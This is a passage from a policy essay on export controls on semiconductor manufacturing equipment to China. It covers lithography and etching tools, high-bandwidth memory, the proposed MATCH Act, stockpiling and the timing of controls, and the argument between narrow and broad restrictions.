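Immersion DUV machines are the next most advanced. They put a layer of water between the lens and the silicon, which lets the light print finer lines. Khan and Flynn describe them as suitable for transistors from 45 down to 7 nanometers. Only ASML and the Japanese company Nikon sell them. But factories also use them for less advanced chips, so a Chinese toolmaker could start by selling to those factories and work up to more demanding customers.

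Etching tools, which cut patterns into the silicon, and deposition tools, which add thin layers to it, are much weaker chokepoints. Khan and Flynn list the United States, Japan and South Korea as sources of one important kind of etching machine, and five economies as sources of the related machines that strip away leftover material. By 2020 the Chinese companies AMEC and Naura had entered the tool business. A ban on simple etching machines would give them customers for products they can already make. There is a better case for banning the most precise etching machines, such as those that remove material one layer of atoms at a time.

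Design software has few suppliers, but a company that already has a copy can keep using it, and Flynn points out that piracy is common even when the seller works hard to prevent it. A cutoff therefore mainly denies updates and support, which matter most to firms designing for the newest factories.

High-bandwidth memory is a good chokepoint in the short run because so few companies supply it, but a doubtful one in the long run. It is made by stacking layers of ordinary computer memory, and the Chinese company CXMT already makes ordinary memory, so China would not start from nothing. Memory also accounts for so much of an AI chip's cost that whoever replaces the foreign suppliers will earn a great deal. A ban on high-bandwidth memory is likely to stay effective only if CXMT also has trouble getting chipmaking tools.

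### Does a tool ban build up Chinese toolmakers?

The main objection to tool controls is that they help Chinese toolmakers in the same way that chip controls help Huawei. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in October 2026 that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own machines faster (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML has a lot of Chinese revenue to lose, but Dassen could still be right.

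An export ban on simple tools may raise a Chinese toolmaker's chance of success as well as its sales. A toolmaker has to run its machines in a working factory to find and fix their faults. But a chip factory that can buy a proven American machine has little reason to try a Chinese one, because a faulty tool can ruin a lot of expensive silicon. A ban gives Chinese factories a reason to try the local machines. The increase in patents among Chinese suppliers after the 2007 China Rule is consistent with this.

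The record up to 2020 is weak evidence of what a strict ban on tools would do. The United States and its partners had long required licenses for advanced tools, and China had not replaced many of those tools. Flynn found this reassuring and attributed it to the tools' difficulty and expense. But governments usually approved licenses for equipment a generation or two behind the best, so Chinese factories could buy most of what they wanted and had little reason to look for substitutes.

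In *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024), Gregory Allen of CSIS examined a period with much stricter controls. He gives more weight to the technical complexity of the machines, and to Chinese policies that predate the controls, than to the controls. If he is right about complexity, Chinese toolmakers should do best with the machines that are easiest to make, whether or not foreign governments restrict them.

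Complexity convincingly explains which tools China masters first. It explains the industry's pace of growth less convincingly, since etching machines were just as complex after the US controls of October 2022 as before. To explain the pace, Allen has to rely on China's older policies, which did exist. Khan and Flynn describe a Chinese plan to achieve independence in chips by 2030, as well as the Made in China 2025 program, which aimed to move the whole supply chain to China.

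However, Beijing had not put much money into tools. One national chip fund had spent $12.7 billion by 2017, with 65% going to chip factories and 8% to tools and materials combined. Officials wanted Chinese tools but were mostly paying for factories full of foreign ones. Losing access to those foreign tools likely changed their priorities. China would probably have built a tool industry anyway, and the controls probably made it a more urgent goal, though nobody has measured by how much.

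CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls* warns that sales of nearly-as-good products pay for the development of better ones. This applies well to etching and deposition tools but poorly to EUV, because there is no market for an EUV machine that nearly works.

### A country-wide ban on immersion DUV machines

China lacks EUV machines, so the current argument is mostly about immersion DUV machines. The Netherlands restricted exports of some of these in 2023, but others remain on sale to Chinese factories that make less advanced chips.

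Supporters of a country-wide ban point out that the same machine can make both older and advanced chips. A factory can print finer patterns than a single exposure allows by exposing the silicon several times, although this is slower and wastes more chips. Once ASML has delivered a machine to a factory that makes chips for cars, nobody outside China can easily check that it is used only for that purpose. A country-wide ban removes the need to check. In 2020 Khan and Flynn made lithography for 45 nanometers and below their highest priority, and complained that the American control list did not cover the more advanced immersion machines.

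They also estimated that a complete and lasting ban would cut Chinese companies' share of world chipmaking capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%. Measured by the number of transistors, which gives more weight to advanced factories, the share would fall from 3% to 0.2%. These estimates assume that every Chinese factory working at 45 nanometers or below would eventually close because it could not replace or repair its machines. The estimates are based on 2019 data that include factories still being planned, and are the most the policy could achieve if China made no substitutes.

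Khan and Flynn thought Chinese factories would eventually fail because they could not keep their machines working. Their evidence was Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker that was installing equipment in a new $6 billion factory when the United States restricted exports to the company in 2018. American and Dutch toolmakers immediately withdrew their support staff, and the factory halted operations. But a factory still being set up depends on the toolmakers' engineers far more than one that has run for ten years. SMIC would probably last much longer without them, though its output might suffer.

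A serious objection to a country-wide ban on lithography machines is that it would give Chinese toolmakers a larger market. If the ban covered only factories that make AI chips, a Chinese lithography company would have few potential customers, and they would need precise machines. A country-wide ban would add every Chinese factory that makes chips for cars and appliances to its potential customers, and some of those factories could use a less precise machine. Sales to them would then help pay for research on more precise machines.

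It could also cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Khan and Flynn argued that toolmakers would lose little in the long run, because demand for chips would stay the same and factories elsewhere would buy the machines instead. This is plausible for EUV machines, which ASML could not make fast enough to meet demand. Investors seem less sure about older machines. JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% in anticipation of new restrictions, according to Darroch's *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026).

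### Controls on components

A government that bans tools can also restrict exports of parts for those tools, to try to stop the target's toolmakers from benefiting from the ban. Chinese machines contain foreign parts, and some of these are very hard to make. They include electrostatic chucks, which hold the silicon flat with an electric charge; radio-frequency generators, which power the electrically charged gas used in etching; and the lasers and optics in lithography machines.

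A tool ban raises the profit that a Chinese toolmaker can expect, so it should be paired with a component ban, which lowers the toolmaker's chance of success. A chip ban needs a tool ban for the same reason. Denying China tools while selling it the parts to build its own would repeat, one step up the supply chain, the mistake that Flynn thought he saw in TaihuLight.

Controls on components also give Chinese suppliers a protected market, but that market gets smaller at each step up the supply chain. Suppose a factory buys $1 billion of etching machines, and radio-frequency generators account for 3% of their cost. A ban on the machines opens a $1 billion market to Chinese toolmakers, while a ban on the generators opens a $30 million market to Chinese generator makers, whose product may be just as hard to develop. Private firms will find the generator market much less attractive, so the state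 will have to pay for more of the research.

The main weakness of controls on components is that they are hard to enforce. A lithography machine is enormous, and its manufacturer knows where each one is. But many components are small, and some have buyers in other industries, so a Chinese toolmaker can order them through another company. Controls on components should therefore work best for parts made specifically for chipmaking tools by one or two firms.

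### The MATCH Act

A bipartisan bill before the US Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would do most of these things at once. As introduced in April 2026, it would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China, name five Chinese chip companies as restricted, and give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on April 22.

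Michael Baumgartner, the Republican who introduced it in the House, offered a revised text for that meeting, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It works in stages:

1. Within 90 days, the Commerce and State Departments, with the Defense and Energy Departments, list the "key chokepoint" tools and components and the Chinese factories that matter most.
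2. American diplomats ask the allies that make such equipment to ban its sale to all of China, and to refuse nearly all supplies to the listed factories.
3. After 240 days, or 300 with an extension, the Commerce Department applies American controls to equipment from any ally that has not done so.

The last step relies on American parts. The United States would claim authority over any foreign machine with any controlled American content, which would almost certainly include ASML's. Servicing would also require a license, and the text defines it broadly enough to cover remote software updates, training and maintenance advice. Existing foreign-owned factories in China are exempt. Under Baumgartner's text, the whole law would expire after five years, so ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* exaggerates when it describes the bill as making controls almost immutable.

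The revised text addresses the component argument by treating every Chinese toolmaker's site as a key factory. Naura and AMEC would therefore gain customers but lose access to foreign parts. The components that officials must consider include electrostatic chucks, DUV light sources, radio-frequency generators, optics and lasers.

Its definition of a chokepoint is less satisfactory. A tool qualifies if China does not make it "in high volume and with capabilities comparable to" the market leader's product. This test depends only on what China makes now, not on how soon it could catch up. An etching machine that a Chinese company is two years from matching would qualify, as would an EUV machine, although banning the etching machine is much more likely to help a Chinese competitor. Until Chinese tools matched the leader's, those good enough to sell would have the home market to themselves.

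One benefit of the definition is that it makes success less valuable to a Chinese firm. Once the firm matched the leader in volume, officials could take the product off the list at the next annual review, and the foreign company could return to compete. The effect would be limited, because the text also sets a minimum list of equipment that stays controlled regardless of Chinese progress, and because Beijing already pushes factories to buy a share of their tools at home.

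Most public criticism has been about who decides. The Dutch foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners," according to Stanciuc. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). The bill's supporters answer that the present arrangement is unfair to American toolmakers. According to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, the bill's stated goal is to close the gaps that let China buy advanced tools from non-American suppliers.

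In July, lawmakers moved to put the MATCH Act and two other China measures into the annual defense bill, and Beijing protested the move (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the bill on December 3 (Political Wire 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Darroch reported on December 7 that Congress was due to vote later that month.

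The MATCH Act may be delayed until 2027. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said that the proposal was too broad and needed changes, and that Congress could run out of time to pass it in 2026, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Sjoerdsma was on his way to Washington that week to argue against the act.

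## Does it matter when the controls are imposed?

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. American officials spent the next year lobbying the Dutch to stop the sale, and the license expired unused on June 30, 2019. The $150 million machine never shipped, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, and ASML lost one order. By the time the Dutch government restricted ASML's better DUV machines in late 2023, Chinese factories had been running such machines for years and were buying nearly half of all the immersion machines ASML sold.

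In 2019, a Chinese company that wanted to build EUV machines had no customers to pay for its research or try out its machines. No Chinese factory ran an EUV machine, so no production line depended on one, and few engineers in China knew how one should perform. In the terms of Acemoglu and Linn's model, the profit from success and the success rate of research were both low. They rise once factories have organized production around a machine. A ban imposed after that leaves behind trained engineers, machines to take apart, and buyers who urgently need a local supplier.

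An early ban can still encourage some research, because firms respond to markets they expect many years ahead, as the drug companies did. It was already predictable in 2019 that Chinese factories would eventually want EUV machines. But when the market is that distant, the state has to fund most of the research.

Waiting also raises the cost to the seller. China accounted for 36% of ASML's sales in 2024, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. The five largest toolmakers together earned $38 billion there, or 39% of their revenue. A government that wants to stop that much trade has to overcome far more opposition, at home and from its allies, than one that blocks a single machine.

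### EUV and DUV

| | EUV machines | Immersion DUV machines |
|---|---|---|
| When the Dutch restricted them | 2019, before any delivery | Late 2023 for the better models, after years of sales |
| On sale to China in 2026 | None | Older models, except to certain factories |
| Chinese version in 2026 | A prototype that has made no chips | First production machines, about five a year |

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that former ASML engineers completed China's EUV prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. The prototype produces EUV light, but its optics are much worse than those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Li's *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (2026) reports that a Shanghai start-up showed a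 15-watt EUV light source in October 2026 that is still three to five years from mass production.

China's DUV program is further along. In July 2026 a state-backed company in Shanghai reportedly began producing immersion machines, with the first due at the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT by the end of the year (ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026)). A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected China to make such machines at commercial scale in the mid-2030s. The forecast could still prove right, because *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML.

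EUV machines are much harder to build than DUV machines, so China would be further behind in EUV whenever the controls had come, and this comparison favors early denial less than it seems to. China also planned to build both machines before either control was imposed. The House Select Committee reproduces a Chinese roadmap from 2015 that called for a domestic immersion DUV machine by 2025 and an EUV machine by 2030. The DUV program has run only about a year behind that schedule, so the Dutch restrictions of 2023 can hardly have started it, though they probably made Chinese factories more willing to try its products.

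Denying EUV early kept China from buying a complete machine to learn from. Ball (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*, calls the decision wise and forward-looking, since few people outside the chip industry had heard of EUV at the time. Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and was testifying to Congress in favor of stricter tool controls.

The late control on DUV undid some of the advantage of controlling EUV early, because older equipment was still being sold. The Shenzhen team salvaged parts from older ASML machines, and about 100 recent graduates work there taking lithography components apart and reassembling them.

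The DUV machines also made China's present chip industry possible. By July 2022, SMIC was producing 7-nanometer chips without EUV. Even after the 2023 restrictions, most Chinese factories could buy an older ASML model, the NXT:1980i, which can also make 7-nanometer chips, though less efficiently. Chinese orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. In April 2026 the Republican chairman of the House committee complained that ASML planned to begin shipping more DUV machines to China as soon as that fall (Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026)). Because the DUV controls were both late and partial, it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from the delay.

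A late control can still restrict servicing. The Biden administration had informally agreed with the Dutch to limit servicing in China, but the Dutch backed away after Donald Trump won the 2024 election (Fortune, 2025).

### Did the tool controls have to come first?

Flynn and Khan wanted controls on chipmaking tools instead of chips. In a more modest version of their argument, both kinds of control are acceptable, but the tool controls must come first. Ball similarly told Congress that the United States had denied China advanced chips but not "the machines that make the machines."

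The controls came in a mixed order. The most important tool control, on EUV, came more than three years before the country-wide chip ban. BIS then put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, but it set a presumption of denial only for licenses covering equipment "uniquely required" to make chips of 10 nanometers and below. One toolmaker applied for 196 licenses to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. BIS approved 110 and refused 22, and the rest were pending or returned.

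In October 2022 the United States restricted AI chips and American tools together. The Dutch restrictions on the better DUV machines took effect 15 months later, in January 2024. BIS didn't restrict high-bandwidth memory until December 2024, when it also put dozens of Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List. So for memory and much of the DUV equipment, the chip ban came first. In the meantime, Chinese chip designers no longer had to compete with Nvidia's best products and could still get many of the foreign inputs they needed. This resembles the earlier worked example, in which a chip ban with leaky tool controls gave the Chinese firm a reason to go ahead.

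The tool controls still worked to some extent. SMIC had once expected to make hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometer wafers (the silicon disks from which chips are cut) each month. In December 2024 its output was still in the low tens of thousands, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. It is therefore too strong to say that tool controls must come first. A tool control that takes effect on the same day as a chip control can be effective, and even a late one can limit how fast factories expand.

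If chip and tool controls can't be imposed together, the tool controls should probably come first. Buyers will stockpile whatever they expect to lose, and stockpiled chips are most valuable for only about four years, whereas a lithography machine can make new chips for much longer. But if Washington had waited for Dutch tool controls before banning AI chips, Chinese companies could have bought Nvidia's best chips for another 15 months, just as the race to train large AI models was speeding up.

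### The cost of giving notice

China's tool purchases rose steeply after October 2022. The industry data below come from SEMI (2023), SEMI (2025), its Japanese counterpart SEAJ (2026) and The Star's *Global semiconductor manufacturing equipment sales dip to US$106.3bil in 2023* (2024). The ASML figures come from the House Select Committee and follow the company's fiscal years.

| Year | Chipmaking tools sold in China | Share of world sales | China's share of ASML's immersion DUV machines |
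|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $28.3 billion | 26% | 26% |
| 2023 | $36.6 billion | 34% | 45% |
| 2024 | $49.6 billion | 42% | 70% |
| 2025 | $49.3 billion | 37% | n/a |

China bought about $30 billion more equipment in 2023 and 2024 than it would have if sales had stayed at their 2022 level. Fear of future controls was probably one reason, but not all of the increase was stockpiling. SEMI attributes the 2024 increase to rapid expansion and government support, and Chinese factories were adding capacity for ordinary chips that no control covered. If they had only been buying early, their purchases should have fallen in 2025, but they hardly changed.

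The gap between American and allied rules made stockpiling easier. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American controls six months late, or never. Chinese companies used the interval to order years' worth of equipment, and Japanese suppliers charged extra for rush delivery.

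A government can sometimes close this gap informally. ASML still had licenses to ship advanced DUV machines in the weeks before the Dutch rules took effect, but it canceled some shipments at the US government's request, according to Capital Brief's *US pressured chip equipment provider to halt China exports*.

High-bandwidth memory is the clearest example of the cost of delay, because the dates are known:

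- February 2024: CXMT reportedly began buying the equipment to make the memory itself, shortly after American commentators had suggested it as a logical next target.
- Late July 2024: Reuters reported that new controls would probably cover the memory. By early August, Chinese companies were stockpiling it on a huge scale.
- December 2, 2024: BIS announced the rule.
- December 31, 2024: Exporters had to comply in full.

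Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in that last month, more than half of the 13 million that Patel and colleagues estimate China obtained in all. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so that month's shipments were enough for about 875,000 chips. By the same estimate, Huawei shipped 805,000 Ascend chips of all kinds in 2025. BIS could have prevented much of this by making the rule effective on the day it was announced, though buyers would still have had the four months after the Reuters report to stock up.

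Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from TSMC. That is enough for about 1.45 million 910C chips, which contain two dies each. American rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. Huawei got the dies because enforcement was too weak, so announcing the rules faster would not have helped.

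CSIS regards delay as one of the greatest weaknesses of the American approach. The United States and its allies have updated their chip controls about once a year, while Chinese companies can place large orders within weeks of a news report. Giving notice spares American sellers and their customers a sudden loss, but Chinese companies may already have bought most of what a control restricts by the time it takes effect.

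### Do stockpiles delay domestic substitutes?

A stockpile weakens a control, but it should also postpone demand for domestic replacements. Suppose Chinese factories need 100 etching machines a year and buy 300 in the year before a ban. The extra 200 cover the first two years of the ban, so the factories buy almost none from Chinese toolmakers until the third. On this reasoning, the stockpile delays both the harm to China and the market-size effect by two years.

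CSIS takes nearly the opposite view, that stockpiling makes the move to domestic supply "easier and less painful." Both effects are real, but they apply to different companies. Huawei gained from its stockpile because it could keep selling chips and retain its customers while SMIC learned to produce the dies. CXMT and the Chinese toolmakers, which sell substitutes for the stockpiled goods, probably lost orders.

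In practice, Chinese toolmakers do not seem to have lost much. Their share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, according to the House Select Committee, even though China was importing large numbers of foreign tools. Noon (2024), in *How Washington Can Save its Semiconductor Controls on China*, cites much higher estimates of their share of sales to Chinese chip factories, at 21% in 2021 and 47% in the first eight months of 2023. The two sets of figures presumably measure different things, but both show strong growth. A factory that fears losing its foreign suppliers has good reason both to stockpile their machines and to try out Chinese ones. Chinese suppliers can also see that a stockpile will run out, so they can start work before the orders arrive, as CXMT did.

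Huawei's output in 2026 shows what the extra time was worth. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected its foreign memory to run out by the end of the year. CXMT would then make only enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, and without more foreign memory Huawei's total output would fall below a million chips. Epoch AI instead estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026:

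| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory of a more common type | 750,000 |
| Remaining stockpile, and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled memory | 80,000 |

Patel and colleagues were nearly right about Chinese high-bandwidth memory, but they did not foresee that Huawei would design a chip, the Ascend 950PR, that apparently needs none. It has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so Huawei aimed it at the part of running an AI model that depends least on moving data quickly. Manufacturers responded to the rare-earth quotas in much the same way. Huawei's stockpile probably helped by keeping the company in business until the new chip was ready.

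The redesign did not make Huawei a match for Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that all 1.5 million chips together have less than 4% of the computing power that Nvidia will ship in 2026. *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy* (RealClearMarkets, 2025), an opinion article critical of the controls, said Huawei was expected to make far more, 5 million chips. Patel and colleagues had given a similar figure, but only for a case where Huawei could get all the memory it wanted.

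### How long does a control need to work?

Supporters of the controls often accept that China will eventually make its own advanced chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* favors strong controls but says that they "can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts." On this view, the controls are worth imposing if AI will advance a great deal during the delay.

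*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), by the Washington think tank IFP, argues for keeping the controls. It estimates that American companies would acquire 31 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones in 2026 if Washington banned all chip exports and stopped smuggling. The ratio would be about 11 or 12 if smuggling continued under the ban, and about four if Nvidia could sell China a version of its newest chip with half the performance. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* also argues for keeping the controls, on the grounds that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030, which supports that view for the rest of the decade.

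Critics answer that a control's effects on Chinese industry will outlast the reason for imposing it. RealClearMarkets writes that "Washington woke the dragon," citing Huawei's plans for four more generations of chips and its own supply of high-bandwidth memory. Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026) describes China's effort to build a complete chip industry as an unintended result of the restrictions. Lifting the controls would not undo that result. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* argues that there is "no way back" to the old supply chain, partly because Chinese companies no longer regard American suppliers as reliable. It also quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, who thought the policy could achieve much of its purpose in "five or six years," but Chinese toolmakers will still be operating after that.

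This disagreement depends heavily on how much weight the distant future gets. Suppose a control is worth $1 billion a year to the United States for five years, but the industry it encourages in China costs the United States a fixed amount every year from the eleventh year on. The control is worthwhile only if that later cost is below about $0.7 billion a year at a discount rate of 8%, or about $2 billion a year at 15%. Someone who thinks AI may settle the contest within a decade should use a high rate, because the later costs may well never matter.

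Noon defends the controls differently, arguing that worrying about China's incentives is "moot" because Beijing has been working toward self-sufficiency at full speed since 2022. The House Select Committee adds that Chinese toolmakers may already have more money than they can usefully spend. This is a good reply to the fear that one more control will lead to more subsidies. It is less convincing about customers, because a new ban can still bring Chinese toolmakers more of them.

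The short-horizon argument also supports some controls much better than others. Memory now limits Huawei's output, so a tighter ban on high-bandwidth memory would reduce the number of chips it could make within a year or so. A ban on DUV machines would take much longer to have an effect, because the machines that make Huawei's chips are already in Chinese factories. IFP therefore recommends chip controls for the near term and a ban on immersion DUV machines for the long term. But that delay also gives Chinese toolmakers time to respond. A DUV ban imposed in 2027 would matter most around 2030, and by then the Shanghai company may be making far more than five machines a year.

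## How many products, firms and countries should the controls cover?

For decades the United States let China buy chipmaking tools that were a generation or two behind the best. As the best tools improved, so did the ones China could buy, and officials called this the sliding scale. President Biden's adviser abandoned this approach on September 16, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). Sullivan said that staying "only a couple of generations ahead" no longer suited the times, and that in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

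BIS issued its October 2022 rules three weeks later. On October 12 Sullivan defended them at Georgetown University with a phrase that think tanks had used for years, "small yard, high fence." The idea is to pick a few technologies, control them strictly, and leave other trade with China alone. Sullivan said the controlled technologies had to include chokepoints.

The two speeches are hard to combine. The size of the yard depends on how many technologies are in it and on how far behind the best product officials set the limit. The October 2022 rules restricted tools for making logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometers and below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometers and below, and storage memory (NAND) with 128 layers or more. The consultant Paul Triolo points out in his early 2026 essay *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that nobody in the industry considered 14 nanometers advanced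 even then, because the leaders were already making chips at 7 and 5. A sliding scale would have moved the limits as the leaders advanced, whereas a fixed limit covers a larger and more ordinary part of the market every year without anyone amending the rule.

### How the yard grew

BIS also amended the rules often. In October 2023 it added several dozen technologies and materials used in chipmaking, and required licenses for exports to 43 more countries through which Chinese buyers might obtain chips. In December 2024 it added 24 types of chipmaking tools, some software, and high-bandwidth memory. The second Trump administration put 80 more Chinese firms on the Entity List in its first few months.

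Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, think this growth was predictable. They compare the present controls with CoCom, the Coordinating Committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. CoCom's founders also wanted a selective list, but it grew for three reasons. Many civilian products had some military use. Presidents used the controls to punish the Soviet Union for unrelated behavior. And members of Congress could always attack an administration for leaving something off, which made officials cautious. In the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

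Officials still face pressure to widen the controls. The United States put six Chinese aerospace firms on the Entity List after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the country in 2023. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno of a daily struggle to keep the controls narrow, against pressure from the Defense Department and other agencies.

In CNAS's *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024), Geoffrey Gertz, who had worked on the policy in the Biden White House, declared it finished. He argued that it could not both fundamentally change the technological competition with China and leave the world economy undisturbed. He expected Donald Trump to use the same controls "at full force." Trump did so for a few months in 2025, halting sales of Nvidia's H20 and of American chip-design software. By August he had reversed both decisions, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions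 on minerals, and in December he agreed to sales of the H200. The controls have since expanded in some areas and shrunk in others, which Gertz did not foresee.

### The argument for narrow controls

A broad control may drive away customers whom it does not cover. Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, the first report in a CSIS series, describe how Chinese chip companies choose their suppliers. Politics aside, these companies would buy the most advanced tools, which mostly come from American or allied firms. Since October 2022, they have often preferred a Chinese tool even when it is worse. If no Chinese tool will do, they look for one from a country with looser rules, and they buy an American tool only as a last resort.

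Design-out is the removal of a country's parts or tools from a product or factory to escape present or future controls. American rules allow a factory that makes chips for washing machines to buy an American etching machine. But the machine will need spare parts and servicing for many years, and the factory's managers have seen the controls expand. If they expect the controls to reach their factory before the machine wears out, they may be better off buying a slightly worse Chinese machine.

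American sellers also withdraw from sales that the rules permit. Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich (2024) cite a New York Federal Reserve study which found that, after new controls, American firms became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those the controls did not target, and formed fewer new relationships. One commenter told BIS that companies without specialist knowledge would "over-comply" with the October 2022 rules because so few people fully understood them. The market that opens to Chinese suppliers is therefore larger than the sales the rules prohibit, and the difference is probably largest when the rules are long and complicated.

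The third part of the argument is that a broad ban gives Chinese toolmakers the market for the simple machines they make best, and the revenue and experience help them build harder ones. Triolo thinks this has happened in memory chips. They are easier to make than logic chips and do not need the most advanced lithography, so restricted memory factories could switch to Chinese tools sooner. Those factories became "incubators" for toolmakers that now apply what they learned to logic chips. American Affairs predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese factory will be able to run with half its tools made in China, even without government support.

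Triolo would remove all the memory controls, including those on the tools. Chinese toolmakers would then lose the customers that the controls reserve for them, but CXMT would also find it easier to make the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei is short of. His proposal would make more sense if BIS could separate tools for ordinary memory from tools for memory that goes into AI chips, but the two overlap a great deal.

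### How strong is the evidence for design-out?

Much of the CSIS evidence comes from interviews with toolmakers, who have an interest in selling to China. Reinsch and colleagues disclose that two of them, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for the research. The interviews may still be accurate, but the researchers acknowledge that public data on which companies are gaining and losing sales in China are scarce.

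The available estimates of the Chinese-made share of China's chipmaking tools conflict. Reinsch and colleagues put it at 21% in 2022 and 40% in 2023. Allen, writing for CSIS in the same month, calculates 9.6% for 2023 by value and cites an outside estimate of 15%. Chinese firms sell cheaper machines, so their share of tenders or machines can be much higher than their share by value, which may explain the gap. The claim that Chinese toolmakers nearly doubled their share in a year relies on the less cautious estimates.

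Allen also disputes the cause. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main maker of storage memory, began replacing American equipment in 2019, when no significant American control applied to it. More than 800 people from the company and its suppliers worked on the replacement full time. YMTC had seen Washington nearly bankrupt the telecommunications firm ZTE in 2018 by cutting off ZTE's American supplies. Document 79, a secret Chinese directive to remove Western technology from the country's digital systems, began circulating weeks before the October 2022 rules, according to reporting that Whitney and colleagues cite.

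These cases support the idea that fear of future controls leads to design-out. But they also suggest that narrow controls don't prevent that fear, because the controls in 2019 were very narrow. Allen concludes that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of a strict policy and few of the benefits. Even Reinsch and colleagues think China would continue on its present path if the United States relaxed its controls.

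Allen's conclusion goes too far, though. If fear had determined what Chinese factories bought from 2018 on, they would have stopped buying American tools wherever they could. By Allen's own figures, the three largest American toolmakers' sales grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024. Some of this was stockpiling, but the factories also installed and ran American machines.

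Foreign toolmakers therefore still have large sales in China to lose. China bought $36.6 billion of chipmaking tools in 2023. If Chinese firms supplied 9.6% to 15% of that, foreign firms sold $31 billion to $33 billion. If the 40% estimate is right, they still sold $22 billion. Most of those foreign machines were legal to sell. Banning them all would shift far more business to Naura and AMEC than Chinese buyers' fear of losing access to foreign tools has so far.

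Some products give Chinese firms less opportunity to replace American suppliers. In a later report on chip-design software, Reinsch found that design-out was a smaller threat to American companies than shortages of skilled workers and poor enforcement. Advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit, is at the other extreme. Most of the equipment is widely available, and China already accounts for 38% of the world's value added in assembling, testing and packaging chips. Whitney and colleagues argue that a broad control on advanced packaging would mainly hurt American companies.

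### The argument for broad controls

A narrow list leaves close substitutes on sale. After October 2022, Nvidia sold China slightly weaker versions of its banned chips, and BIS later judged that these gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability," according to a CSIS report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025). Chinese firms ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia chips for 2023 and 2024. Because these substitutes were available, the rule denied Chinese firms very little computing power and gave Huawei few new customers, so a narrow list also limits the market-size effect.

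Buyers of chipmaking tools also gain know-how, because foreign toolmakers train their staff and help them plan factories and fix problems. Before October 2022, some toolmakers developed advanced manufacturing processes for Chinese clients under contract, according to Allen's industry sources. In late 2024, American firms could still legally help factories that made older chips. Etching machines, like DUV machines, can be used for several generations of chips, and Reinsch and colleagues note that a customer can lie about which generation it is making.

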